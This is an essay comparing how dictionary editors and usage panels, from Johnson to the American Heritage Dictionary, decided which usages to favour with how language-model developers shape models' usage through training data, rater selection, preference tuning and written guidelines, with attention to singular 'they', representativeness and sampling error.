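# What dictionary-making teaches about deciding which language an AI model should produce

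## How dictionaries and language models come to favour some usages

A language norm is a shared expectation about which words, spellings and constructions are acceptable. Many norms develop among speakers without planning. Others come from small groups such as dictionary editors, official language academies, broadcasters' style committees and, now, the companies that develop large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model writes by predicting, piece by piece, what text should come next. Its developers shape those predictions through the texts they collect, the people they pay to judge answers and the guidelines they write. Through this work, a model comes to favour "color" over "colour", or "he" over "they". Dictionary-makers have faced similar choices for centuries and left a good record of how they chose and what went wrong.

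### Prescribing and describing

A prescriptive dictionary-maker tells people which usage is correct or preferable, while a descriptive one records how people use the language. Samuel Johnson, whose English dictionary appeared in 1755, began with a prescriptive aim but gave up much of it as he worked.

According to Harvard Library's *Dictionary Johnson*, a group of London publishers saw a sizable market for a comprehensive English dictionary and approached Johnson in 1746. The next year Johnson laid out a *Plan* in a letter to the Earl of Chesterfield, a government minister whose patronage he hoped for. He wrote that one great end of the work was "to fix the English language". He called all change an evil in itself and proposed to brand barbarous words with "some note of infamy", even when good writers had used them, as the poet John Dryden had used "worser". Even in the *Plan*, though, he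 doubted that words could last unchanged, because the people who make them change too.

After eight years of work, Johnson no longer believed he could stop the language from changing. In *Preface to the Dictionary* (1755), he admitted that he had flattered himself with that hope for a while, and wrote that a lexicographer who expects to "embalm his language" deserves the same laughter as an elixir said to give a thousand years of life. He observed that no nation had kept its words unchanged, and that French had visibly altered despite the academy that was supposed to guard it. Languages change, he argued, because trade mixes speakers, scientific terms enter ordinary talk, and translators bring in foreign phrasing. Defending some uncertain definitions, he wrote that lexicographers "do not form, but register the language".

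Johnson had only partly changed his mind. In the same *Preface*, he wrote that lexicographers have a duty to "correct or proscribe" absurdities, and he hoped to slow the decay of the language, though nobody could cure it. His practice was just as mixed. Although he preferred uniform spelling, he spelled "deceit" without a *p* and "receipt" with one because the great majority of writers did.

Later dictionaries combine the two aims in different proportions. Philip Gove, who edited the American dictionary *Webster's Third* (1961), strongly favoured description. *Ain't That the Truth* (Humanities magazine, 2009) quotes his view that a dictionary's basic responsibility is "to record language, not set its style". He also thought that the wrong word in the wrong setting could do a person serious harm, which is one reason descriptive dictionaries still carry warnings.

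### Labels, notes and the standard variety

The shortest kind of warning is a label. In Merriam-Webster's *Usage Labels*, the American publisher's guide to its own dictionary, "slang" marks words that suit extremely informal settings. "Nonstandard" marks a few words, such as "irregardless", that many people disapprove of but that have some currency in reputable contexts. The scholar Giovanni Iamartino, quoted by the language-advice site Quick and Dirty Tips, holds that early labels stigmatised words and that modern ones simply describe them. This slightly overstates the change, because Merriam-Webster concedes that no satisfactory objective test for slang exists, and editors must still judge which words get the label.

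A usage note is more detailed. It is a short comment in a dictionary entry on whether people accept a form, which people, and where. Merriam-Webster, which calls its longer notes "usage paragraphs", gives "aggravate" as an example. Writers have used the word to mean "annoy" since the 17th century, but critics began to object only around 1870. This sense seems more common in speech and casual writing than in published prose. A reader can use these facts to decide whether to risk it in a job application. The American Heritage Dictionary also reports the votes of a usage panel, a selected group that its editors poll on disputed forms.

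A label such as "nonstandard" makes sense only in relation to a standard variety, the form of a language that schools, publishers and public bodies treat as correct. Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi (2026), in *Versteasch du mi?*, draw on earlier sociolinguistic work to list the features of such a variety. It applies across regions, people there regard it as the best form of the language, and grammars and dictionaries set down its rules. Institutions also enforce it, which distinguishes it from ordinary habit. The belief that one variety is correct and the others are errors is called standard-language ideology.

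### How a model gets its manner of writing

Training starts with an enormous collection of texts, called a corpus. The model predicts the next fragment of each text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right fragment more likely. This produces a base model, which can only continue text. It is something like a descriptive dictionary without labels, in that it gives frequent forms high probabilities and rare forms low ones.

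However, people write down only some of the language they use. Platzgummer and colleagues cite the argument that universal schooling and mass literacy first produced enough uniform text for this kind of modelling to work. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) compares how models and people express obligation, and finds that models underuse "should", "have to" and contractions. It attributes this largely to training on formal text, which is plausible, but the study did not establish the cause.

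Next, the developer gives the model sample answers to imitate, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing it. This is called supervised fine-tuning or instruction tuning. It can narrow a model's choices sharply. *The One-Word Census* (2026) gave 105 models 96 short prompts, such as "Pick a word". It then tested OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. The base model gave the most popular answer among the 105 models 23% of the time. After supervised fine-tuning, it did so 54% of the time.

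Part of that jump is the model learning to answer at all. But *The One-Word Census* also measured the base models' probabilities without asking them for answers. Among the six or so leading answers to each prompt, the base models already ranked the general favourite first in 56–68% of cases, compared with 17% by chance. So the preference comes from the corpus, and the sample answers strengthen it.

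The next stage is preference tuning, in which a rater, a person who compares or scores outputs, picks the better of two answers, and training makes answers of that kind more likely. Because human judgements are slow and costly, developers often train a reward model to predict which output a rater would prefer, or have another AI model do the judging. A rater who compares two explanations of a tax rule is thinking about the rule, but training also makes the spelling in the preferred explanation more likely. Something like this may explain why *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) reports that preference tuning made models less likely to match a user's British spelling in nine of ten model families.

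Written guidelines are the most visible part of the process. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, presents its Model Spec as its formal framework for model behaviour in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI's outline of the Model Spec covers formatting and a default conversational manner that is "warm, empathetic, and helpful". Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's constitution* that Anthropic's counterpart, a constitution for its model Claude, "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the text to rank responses and to produce synthetic training data, meaning examples that a model writes. Guidelines thus reach the model in the ways already described, as text to imitate and as a standard for judging answers.

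*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared model and human texts in several genres, from spoken conversation to academic writing. The models tended to use longer words in every genre and more nominalisations in nearly every genre, such as "the implementation of" where a person might write "implementing". Developers are unlikely to have asked for these tendencies.

### Singular "they" in an entry and in an output

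Both processes affect the use of "they" for one person. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) distinguishes a generic use ("any expert worth their salt") from a specific one, where "they" refers to a particular individual whose gender is unknown or non-binary. The usage note at *they* in the American Heritage Dictionary dates "they" with a singular antecedent back to at least 1300 and quotes Thackeray and Shaw. Purists have still often called it ungrammatical, as the blog The Web of Language notes.

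The dictionary's editors had evidence from both votes and usage, and the two disagreed. American Heritage reports that 80% of its panel rejected a sentence about a person and "the hours they put in" in 1996, but only 48% rejected it in 2015. The panel was less accepting of "they" for a specific person. 58% rejected a sentence thanking an anonymous reviewer for "their helpful comments", and only 27% accepted "they" for a known person who identifies as neither male nor female. Grammarphobia (2016), a language blog, describes a study by Darren LaScotte in which 71% of participants chose "they" when writing about "the ideal student". LaScotte's participants were writing and the panellists were judging, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but the ordinary writers were clearly more accepting of "they" than the panel.

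The American Heritage editors entered both singular uses of "they" as senses without a label and described the dispute in the usage note. The editors suggest that writers who dislike the construction recast the sentence in the plural, but warn that this sometimes spoils the meaning. Gardner recounts in *Who's Afraid of They?* that the Oxford English Dictionary and Merriam-Webster both announced additional meanings of "they" in 2019.

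Nobody writes an entry for "they" in a language model. The training corpus contains every use of the word, the plural far more often than any other. The people who write sample answers use "they", "he or she" or a plural according to habit or house style, and raters then choose between answers for all sorts of reasons. The form the model favours is a by-product of this process unless a developer intervenes on purpose. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025), for example, describes training open models on examples of gender-inclusive proofreading and translation in Polish.

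Recognising how the pronoun is used is no longer much of an obstacle for language models. Hartmann asked people and models to classify 174 uses from Reddit as plural, generic or specific. The best model got 94.5% right, compared with 86.2% for the majority vote of the human annotators.

Older evidence suggests that models often fail to keep gender-neutral wording when they rewrite a text. In April 2025, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026), in *ProText*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite texts from a set of 640 in a journalistic or humorous style. Where the original had "he" or "she", the models got the gender wrong less than 5% of the time. Where it had "they" or no pronoun, they often used "he" or "she" to match the stereotype of the job or title. One original used "they" for a Mrs. Thompson throughout, and GPT-4o changed this to "she" in the narration but left "they" in a quotation.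 Newer models may do better, but Hartmann's sorting test can't show whether they do, because it didn't involve writing.

In *Do language models practice what they preach?* (2024), Watson, Lee and colleagues measured how probable "they" was, compared with "he" and "she", when nine still older models completed sentences about a named person. Prompts asking for "correct" or "natural" language produced rates of "they" closest to those produced by prompts asking the models to sound conservative. The models also used gender-neutral forms more often when the prompt drew attention to word choice. Their recommendations were therefore a poor guide to what they would write.

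### Advising and producing

A dictionary can leave the choice of usage to the writer. Noah Webster, who founded the American dictionary line that bears his name, thought a lexicographer should collect and define words and then "leave the author to select from them at his pleasure", in a passage that Humanities quotes. A reader of the American Heritage note can see that 58% of the panel objects and still thank the reviewer for "their" comments. But a model writing that thank-you letter has to use some pronoun or reword the sentence to avoid one. Either way it chooses a usage, even if nobody at the company considered the question.

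Dictionaries cannot avoid favouring some usages either. Johnson acknowledged that he listed a word under the spelling he preferred. But where he saw no reason to choose, as with "choak" and "choke" or "soap" and "sope", he sometimes entered both. A language model writing a sentence has to use one spelling, and the reader doesn't see a usage label or the alternative.

Language models also change more than the user requested. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that models told to make only minimal edits to people's essays still cut pronouns by 31–56% and increased adjectives by 40–87%.

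The contrast has limits, because a school or a newspaper can turn a dictionary's advice into a rule, and a user can tell a model which form to use or correct the draft afterwards. But users have to notice a form before they can correct it, and people who ask a model for a letter mostly want the letter, unlike people who open a dictionary because they already have a doubt about a word.

### Legitimacy, representativeness and drift

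If someone's choice will prevail either way, it matters what entitles them to make it. A norm is legitimate if the people it binds have good reason to accept that the body that set it had the right to do so. Johnson raised this question himself in the *Plan*, asking "who shall judge the judges?" He answered by appealing to other people's authority. The late poet Alexander Pope had picked many of the writers Johnson would quote, and Chesterfield had encouraged Johnson to give his own opinion. When a company publishes its guidelines, people can inspect the norm, which is useful but doesn't give them sufficient reason to accept it.

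Representativeness is how closely a group of judges, or a corpus, matches the population it is meant to stand for. Johnson worked from books, never went down a mine or aboard a ship to collect words, and dismissed much of the vocabulary of working people as too fleeting to preserve. Panels can also be unrepresentative. When American Heritage asked about "they" for a known non-binary person, 4% of panellists born before 1945 approved, against 40% of those born later, so the overall result depended heavily on the panel's ages. For models, the question applies to both raters and texts. The South Tyrolean dialects of German are the everyday speech of about 300,000 people in northern Italy, and Platzgummer and colleagues find them largely absent from training data.

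Drift is change over time in usage, in judges' opinions or in a model's output, and the gaps that result between them. Johnson knew that while a dictionary goes to press "some words are budding, and some falling away". The share of the American Heritage panel that rejected one construction fell from 80% to 48% over 19 years, though the construction was already some seven centuries old. Models may also influence human usage. *The Deontic Gap* cites evidence that words which models favour are entering human speech, which will supply part of the next corpus.

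## Who is chosen to judge usage

The American Heritage panel split by age when it voted on "they" for a non-binary person, so the result would have been different if the editors had invited other people. In the 1960s, the editors chose panellists for their distinction as writers and sometimes for their opinions about dictionaries. When OpenAI hired people to judge its models' answers in the early 2020s, it looked for contractors who agreed with its own researchers.

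### The American Heritage panel

The panel came out of the quarrel over *Webster's Third*. That dictionary, published in 1961, used few "slang" labels, and its entry for "ain't" noted that many cultivated speakers used the word. Newspapers and critics were furious. James Parton, the president of the American Heritage Publishing Company, tried to take over Merriam-Webster, failed, and decided to publish a rival dictionary that would give firmer advice. David Skinner, a writer who later joined the panel, tells the story in *The Dictionary and Us* (Washington Examiner, 2018). William Morris, the new dictionary's editor, proposed polling eminent writers, and Parton saw that famous names would help sales. The first ballot went out in 1964, five years before the dictionary appeared.

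Skinner describes the original panel as "more august than representative". It included the poets Langston Hughes and Marianne Moore and the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Glenn Seaborg. Of its 105 members, 11 were women and 6 were under 50. The scholar Patrick Kilburn counted 28 born in the 19th century and asked what "such a huddle of arthritic ancients" could tell anyone about the language of 1970. Within a couple of years of publication, more than a tenth of the panel had died. Skinner's earlier Washington Examiner article, *Wars of Words*, gives the same age figures but puts the membership at 95, so the proportions are approximate.

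Some members, such as Jacques Barzun and Dwight Macdonald, had already attacked *Webster's Third* in magazines, so the editors could easily predict what they would think of "ain't".

The membership changed slowly because panellists usually stayed until they died and the editors invited only a handful of new people in a typical year, according to Adweek (2013). The third edition of 1992 was an exception. The linguist Geoffrey Nunberg, who headed the panel, told the Stanford University News Service that he had inherited a group of mainly older white men. He and his colleagues recruited 75 new members, emphasising women, minorities, younger people and linguists, which brought the total to 173. Nunberg wanted more women partly for fairness and partly so that the editors could compare men's and women's votes on words such as "man".

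Later editors looked beyond the literary circles of New York. Steve Kleinedler, a former executive editor, recalls in Grammar Girl's *Asking experts about language* that they sought people from all parts of the country and from other kinds of writing, including graphic novels. One recruit, the cartoonist Alison Bechdel, announced her invitation on the blog Dykes to Watch Out For (2006) and joked that she now had to set an example "in my lofty new position of linguistic authority".

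The editors also considered politics when choosing panelists. Skinner, who joined in 2004 without having won any prizes, believes that being young and conservative helped. Soon afterwards, the dictionary's staff asked Skinner to suggest other conservatives and Republicans, although the panel had begun as a conservative body.

The American Heritage Dictionary's usage panel had nearly 200 members by the time it closed. *The Usage Panel*, from the same dictionary, lists their names and occupations. Most are writers, journalists or professors, but the list also includes a physician and an attorney, and the Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia had also served. The editors had made the panel more varied in sex, age, region and politics, but they still wanted people whose work required "mastery of language". The publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, closed the panel on 1 February 2018, citing falling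 demand for printed dictionaries.

### Contractors, volunteers and AI judges

The best-documented early raters worked on InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers by quality, wrote replies to delicate prompts, and named the cultural groups whose sensitive speech they felt able to recognise. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and looked for about 75% agreement. None of the tests covered grammar, spelling or dialect.

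Choosing raters in this way makes them stand-ins for the researchers, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were training the model towards their own preferences as well as the contractors'. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Coyne (2026) calls this "extension", because the raters extend the designers' judgements to cases that the designers have no time to judge. Coyne recounts that Anthropic, in the same year as Ouyang and colleagues' paper, instead selected crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model and did not filter them by agreement. This is closer to how American Heritage chose its panel, though Anthropic did not require prize-winning writers.

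Nineteen of the InstructGPT contractors answered a demographic survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, but with so few replies 22% is only about four people. Three quarters were under 35, whereas almost everyone on the first American Heritage panel was over 50. Contractors on an earlier OpenAI project, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), were more likely to be white and American. OpenAI said in 2022 that it could not legally hire contractors by demographic criteria. The mix therefore depended on who used the hiring platforms and who passed the tests, and it could change a great deal without anyone deciding whose English the model should learn.

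Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their group of contractors was "clearly not representative" of the people who would use the models. They also hired a second group from the same companies without giving them a screening test, and this group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. This is some evidence that the screening did not cause the preference. But InstructGPT was much better than GPT-3 at following instructions, and people who agree about that could still disagree about questions of usage, such as how to use "they".

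In Iceland, judges were recruited specifically to improve a model's Icelandic. The country's president led a delegation to American technology companies in May 2022, which led to a collaboration between OpenAI and Miðeind, an Icelandic language-technology company. According to OpenAI's *Government of Iceland*, Miðeind's chief executive, Vilhjálmur Þorsteinsson, assembled 40 volunteers to help train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. A volunteer entered a prompt, picked the best of four answers and edited it into an ideal one. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model wrote "fersk hrein vindur" ("fresh clean wind"), whose adjectives do not agree with the masculine noun, and the corrected text has "ferskur hreinn vindur".

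Educated Icelanders would mostly make the same correction, so it hardly matters which 40 of them Þorsteinsson found. Who volunteers could matter more when the choice is between an imported word and an Icelandic coinage. The government has a department that coins new terms, such as "tölva" for a computer, and volunteers might like these more or less than other Icelanders do. OpenAI does not give the volunteers' ages, regions or occupations. *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), from Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, describes the government's preparations for a public campaign to identify toxic and biased text, and argues that such decisions "should ideally not be left up to tech companies alone".

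Some recent pools are much larger. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) used 550 raters, ten for each scenario, to decide which of two actions was preferable. The raters' tendencies were consistent across nationalities, ages and genders, so a pool's make-up does not affect every kind of judgement. But these raters were judging conduct, and usages are often disputed because groups differ over them.

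Removing raters for quality control can also change the result, because it changes who gets to judge. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dropped the most inconsistent raters, and the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

Ordinary users judge answers too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that by January 2024 people in 193 countries could give feedback on ChatGPT. They are a far more varied group than 40 contractors, but they choose whether to rate an answer, and those who do may differ from those who don't.

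AI judges cost much less than human ones, and Coyne reports that, in initial studies, models trained on AI rankings did about as well on benchmarks as models trained on human rankings, or better. When an AI judge applies written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution, its interpretation of a word like "polite" comes largely from its training texts. The people who wrote the principles therefore influence its verdicts, and so do the people who wrote those texts, though nobody asked them to. In a method called Collective Constitutional AI, the developer asks an outside group, chosen to be representative, to supply the principles.

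### Expertise and representativeness

One can defend a panel by arguing that its members know more about usage than other people, or that they resemble the people they speak for. American Heritage relied on expertise. 93% of its panel voted against using "disinterested" to mean "uninterested", although many people use it that way. The Millions' *Prescriptivists vs. Descriptivists* (2012) concludes that for this dictionary "the consensus of knowledgeable people determines correctness".

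Anthony Wolk, an English professor, objected that a "non-randomly chosen panel" was bound to be biased. Wolk had taught a class of about 40 black students for whom "ain't" was an ordinary word, and thought the dictionary was disenfranchising them. Skinner replies in the Washington Examiner that people buy a desk dictionary for guidance on standard English, so it need not represent every variety. Skinner adds that the panel had less influence than Wolk supposed, since only 226 of the 502 usage notes in the 1971 printing reported its opinions.

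Skinner's reply answers only part of Wolk's objection. A guide to standard English can reasonably leave out people who don't write it, but the panel should still resemble the people who do. The first panel had more than eight men for every woman, so it probably didn't resemble even the teachers, editors and writers of its day.

Expertise also does not settle some of the questions that people most want settled. For the 1992 edition, Nunberg's panel considered a sentence that used "early man" and "modern man" to mean people in general, and 92% of the men and 58% of the women accepted it. The editors had chosen both groups for their command of English, so skill is unlikely to explain the difference and gives no reason to follow one group over the other.

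The novelist David Foster Wallace, who also served on the panel, called it an "oligarchic device" in *Tense Present*. He wrote that it tried to reconcile egalitarians with traditionalists, and that most linguistic liberals dismissed it as "sham-populism". A reader who sees that 58% of a panel objects to a usage may mistake the figure for an opinion poll, even though the editors chose the panelists.

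Coyne argues that the right choice of model raters depends on what the developer wants from them. A developer who wants to know whether an answer is true needs raters with relevant knowledge, while one who wants to know what a community thinks needs a sample of that community. If the raters are meant to settle a question with some authority of their own, like a small legislature, they should be a random or representative group. If they only extend the designers' judgement, they don't need to be expert or representative, but the designers remain responsible for the result and should not present it as the public's choice.

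Coyne also distinguishes representativeness from diversity, which means including a wide range of people whatever their share of the population. Diversity is more useful for finding out whom a word might hurt, because a small group may notice what everyone else misses. Most members of the first American Heritage panel were old, so despite its faults the panel was well placed to judge "senior citizen". Only 47% accepted the term, and several members complained that it was an irritating euphemism.

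### Speakers, users or readers

Editors who want a representative panel still have to decide whom it should represent. If the aim is to record how people use English, Wolk's students belong in the population, along with everyone who speaks English as a second language. But asking people for their opinions is a poor way to find out how they use the language, and editors can examine texts and recordings instead.

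Usage notes mostly help writers judge how an audience might react to a word. Kleinedler explained this in an exchange on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, using the example of someone thinking of using "irregardless" in a formal setting. In the same exchange, the psychologist Steven Pinker, who chaired the panel at the time, argued in *A new dictionary-related inquiry* (Pinker, 2012) that no dictionary could survive commercially if it defied "the current community of careful writers". Pinker refers to writers rather than an audience, but someone who wants to avoid embarrassment in a job application needs to know how employers would react, and prize-winning novelists are at best a rough substitute for employers.

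For a language model, the obvious population is its users. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to work out what the person who wrote a prompt wanted. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and for most of the project the company admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. The contractors were therefore guessing at the wishes of another unrepresentative group. Even a perfect sample of users would miss some of the people affected. When a user asks a chatbot for a letter of condolence, for example, the reader is a bereaved person who had no part in choosing the words.

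It is hard to see how one pool of raters could represent everyone who matters. Coyne recommends breaking the judging into separate dimensions and choosing suitable raters for each. Doing this for every point of usage would be too expensive, but few forms are seriously disputed. American Heritage consulted its panel on a couple of hundred entries and let its staff handle the rest. A developer could similarly use a separate panel of readers for disputed forms such as singular "they" and ordinary raters for everything else.

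### Sampling error and selection bias

Even when a panel is meant to represent the right population, its result can be wrong for two reasons. Sampling error comes from asking only some of the people, and it shrinks as the panel grows. Selection bias comes from choosing people in a way that favours one opinion, and a larger panel does not reduce it.

If editors draw *n* judges at random, the share of the panel that accepts a form will, in 95% of draws, fall within about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of *p*, the share of the population that accepts it. If half the population accepts the form, the margin is 15.5 percentage points for 40 judges, 9.6 points for 105 and 6.9 points for 200. The size of the population hardly matters, so a random panel of 40 would be about as accurate for Iceland as for the United States.

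Now suppose 60% of women and 40% of men accept the form. In a population with equal numbers of each, 50% accept it. A panel of 11 women and 94 men will on average report (11 × 60 + 94 × 40) / 105, or about 42%. The table compares this panel with some alternatives. Its margins of error are slightly smaller than those above because they treat the numbers of women and men as fixed.

| Panel | Average result | Margin of error |
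|---|---|---|
| 105 judges, 11 of them women | 42% | 9.4 points |
| 1,050 judges, 110 of them women | 42% | 3.0 points |
| 105 judges, about half of them women | 50% | 9.4 points |
| 105 judges, 11 of them women, with women's votes weighted to count for half | 50% | 15.3 points |

The panel of 1,050 is in some ways worse than the panel of 105. A typical result from the smaller panel is 42%, give or take 9 points, which includes the true figure of 50%. The larger panel narrows the range to 39–45%, which seems to rule out the true figure.

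Weighting the votes removes the bias, but half the result then depends on 11 women, and the margin of error grows to about that of a random panel of 40. Nunberg's 75 recruits were a better remedy because they gave the editors more women to ask.

The votes on "man" suggest that a panel's ratio of women to men could realistically distort its result. If women and men in general had shared the views of the women and men on the 1992 panel, 75% of the population would have accepted the sentence, but a panel with the 1964 ratio would have reported 88%.

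Kleinedler told Grammar Girl that the difference between 86% and 74% approval was "not statistically valid". By the formula for sampling error, this is too cautious, since two separate random groups of 200 would rarely differ by 12 points by chance alone. But the editors chose the panellists rather than drawing them at random, and the formula doesn't account for that. This is a stronger reason than sampling error to distrust small differences.

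These margins apply only loosely to model raters, because the raters do not all vote on the same question. To save money, OpenAI gave most of the InstructGPT comparisons to only one contractor each. The reward model learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts, which averages out many careless choices, but the rankings still came from about 40 people. If most of them disliked contractions, more prompts would only have trained the reward model more reliably to score contractions lower. AI judges are the extreme case, because a developer can collect millions of verdicts from one model, with almost no sampling error, and still keep whatever bias that model has.

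### What developers disclose

Correcting a skewed pool of raters requires knowing who is in it. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) tests a method based on sortition, the choosing of people by lot, in this case so that the group matches a population. It uses PRISM, a dataset that pairs raters' choices with details about the raters, and notes that public preference data rarely include details this fine. Sortition balances only recorded traits, so a group that matches the population by age and sex could still consist entirely of people who write "colour" rather than "color".

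Preference datasets usually record much less. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the available ones typically contain a prompt, the candidate answers and a label for the preferred answer. Nobody can tell from these records whether women and men chose differently, let alone reweight their votes.

Published descriptions of raters are often incomplete. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' disclosures, found details of the InstructGPT contractors but nothing on how OpenAI hired, selected and prepared raters for GPT-4 and later work. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) examined academic papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025 and found that they often underreport raters' demographics, pay and training. It rightly cautions that missing information does not prove poor practice. A developer may have chosen its raters carefully without reporting it,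 but outsiders cannot check.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on what they disclose. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) lists data labour, the human work behind training data, among the subjects on which most or all developers had stayed opaque across two editions. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that in the next edition, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored on average about five times as many points as the nine others on "upstream" matters, which include data and labour. The companies with the most direct influence on the public's language therefore tend to disclose the least about how they make their models.

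Even a perfect score would leave much unknown about whose usage a model has learned. The labour question in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers how companies pay data workers, where the workers are and what protections they have, but not their ages, first languages or the variety of English they learned at school.

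## How the question is put to the judges

The same judges can give very different answers about the same word. In the 1960s, 99% of the first American Heritage panel rejected "It ain't likely", but 16% accepted "ain't I?" in speech. David Skinner notes in the Washington Examiner that this minority agreed with *Webster's Third*, whose entry for "ain't" had caused outrage. A reader who saw only the vote on "It ain't likely" would think the panel almost unanimously rejected the word. Developers who collect ratings of model answers have a similar problem, because raters' apparent preferences depend on which texts they see and what they are told to look for.

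### The American Heritage ballots

The panel considered about 600 items for the first edition. Steve Kleinedler, the former executive editor, told Grammar Girl that the editors sent out 20 or 30 questions at a time, three or four times a year, starting with the letter A. Critics later complained that the editors had not chosen the items systematically. People had already argued about many of the items, such as "irregardless" and "disinterested", during the quarrel over *Webster's Third*. Choosing these made sense for editors who wanted to give advice on disputed points, but the results can't show how strict the panel was about English in general.

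The editors usually put a disputed form in a sample sentence, and the rest of the sentence could affect the vote. In the Los Angeles Times' *Word For Word*, a new panellist described struggling with a first ballot, in which several questions had a blank where a pronoun should go. The panellist chose "his" for a child with a rash on "(blank) hands", joking that girls would hardly mind being left out, but chose "his or her" for a child who wants to become a doctor. Both sentences raise the same grammatical question, so an editor who had tested only one would have been misled about this panellist's views. The editors had not offered "his/her" as an option, so nobody could vote for it.

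The editors asked Skinner whether "manning" was acceptable in the sentence "Members of the League of Women voters will be manning the registration desk". He thought it was, but only if the writer meant to mock the League gently. He found it hard to concentrate on the disputed word whenever something else in a sentence seemed badly written. Kleinedler acknowledged this problem. When the staff could not tell whether panellists had objected to the form being tested or to another part of the sentence, they asked a similar question the next year without the ambiguity.

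The wording of the question could also push panellists towards an answer. Time magazine printed several questions from the dictionary's archives. One from the 1960s began by stating that most dictionaries and usage manuals define "sick at one's stomach", then asked whether "to" could replace "at", and 53% said no. In the 1970s, the editors introduced "prioritize" as a "new coinage" and asked whether it was acceptable, and 96.7% said no. When they asked again in 1997, only 47% disapproved. Most of this fall probably reflects a real change in opinion, since the word had become familiar and the panel had many new members. But people who dislike new words are more likely to reject one if they have just been told it is new, and we can't tell from the two votes how much difference this made.

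Panellists sometimes voted against a word because they didn't know it, rather than because they disliked it. Fifty-seven per cent of the panel once disapproved of "sexism", and according to Alma Graham, an editor at the dictionary, this was because they didn't know what it meant. Later ballots allowed more qualified answers, but these could also be misread. The panellist Anne Curzan told Michigan Public (2014) that she had voted "somewhat acceptable" on "hot-button fashion", meaning a popular fashion. She had never heard the phrase and could not find it in databases, and her students told her that they didn't say it. If an editor counted her vote as one in favour, the dictionary would report support for an expression that Curzan had no evidence anyone used.

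William Morris, the first editor, also circulated the panellists' best remarks among the panel, including Katherine Anne Porter's description of "myself" in "He invited Mary and myself" as "detestable". Anyone who read this before voting on a similar point was no longer giving a fully independent opinion.

The biggest hint that something might be wrong with a form was its presence on the ballot. Skinner often saw nothing wrong with a sample sentence and felt "like the slow kid in class". He then searched other dictionaries and usage guides for the error he assumed was there. A panellist who does this reports what usage guides object to rather than how the sentence strikes an educated reader.

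Readers who aren't looking for errors miss many of them. Joseph Williams's 1981 essay *The phenomenology of error*, which a Language Log post of the same name recommends, contains about 100 deliberate errors, and readers absorbed in his argument could overlook nearly all of them. If judges had voted on the same forms, large majorities would probably have rejected many of them. Such a vote is still useful because some readers, such as teachers marking essays, do look for errors. But it is a poor guide to how many people would notice a form in a letter or a news article.

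Kleinedler said the editors usually asked whether panellists would use a form in "edited prose", but sometimes asked about casual or formal speech. A panellist who voted against a form might therefore use it every day in conversation.

### Asking judges what they observe

Sterling Leonard tried to keep judges' dislikes out of their answers by asking them about other people's usage. He ran a survey for the National Council of Teachers of English in the United States to find out which rules were worth teaching. The Council published it in 1932, after his death, as *Current English Usage*. *A Study of Present-day English Usage* (Otsuki, 1971) reprints part of the instructions. Leonard told the judges to score each expression by the usage they observed and to ignore their own views of what people should say. A judge who detested "like" as a conjunction but saw it in standard literary use was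 to put it in the highest category.

Leonard asked judges to place each expression in one of four categories: formally correct English, English that is fully acceptable in conversation and informal writing, trade or technical English, and popular or "illiterate" speech. His first ballot, of 102 expressions, drew replies from 229 judges: 30 linguists, 30 editors, 22 authors, 19 businessmen and about 128 teachers of English and speech. He sent a second ballot of about 130 expressions only to linguists and English teachers, and Ebner (2017) reports in *Proper English Usage* that only 49 people returned it.

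In Leonard's survey, an expression counted as "established" if at least 75% of the judges placed it in formal or informal cultivated English, "illiterate" if fewer than 25% did, and "disputable" if the result fell in between. Otsuki compares the linguists' verdicts with those of the judges as a whole. Both groups rated 71 of the 230 expressions established, 64 disputable and 38 illiterate. They disagreed about the other 57, and the linguists gave the more favourable verdict on 46 of these. For example, the linguists rated "It is me" established, while the judges as a whole rated it disputable.

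If all the judges had simply reported what they heard and read, the linguists would probably have disagreed with the others in both directions about equally often. Linguists may have been better observers, or the other judges may have let their disapproval affect their reports. Albert Marckwardt and Fred Walcott objected in 1938 that Leonard had still collected opinions about usage, not facts about it. Ebner also treats the survey as a study of attitudes, and notes that Leonard underlined the disputed part of each expression. Leonard's judges therefore got much the same hint as Skinner that something might be wrong.

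Even so, Leonard's judges were much more tolerant than the American Heritage panel of the 1960s. They rated as established the split infinitive in "We can expect the commission to at least protect our interests", while the American Heritage panel divided evenly over the one in "To better understand the miners' plight". Leonard's judges also rated as established the singular "they" in "Did they leave any message?", asked about a telephone call. Some three decades later, 95% of the American Heritage panel rejected the singular "their" in "nobody thinks the criticism applies to their own work".

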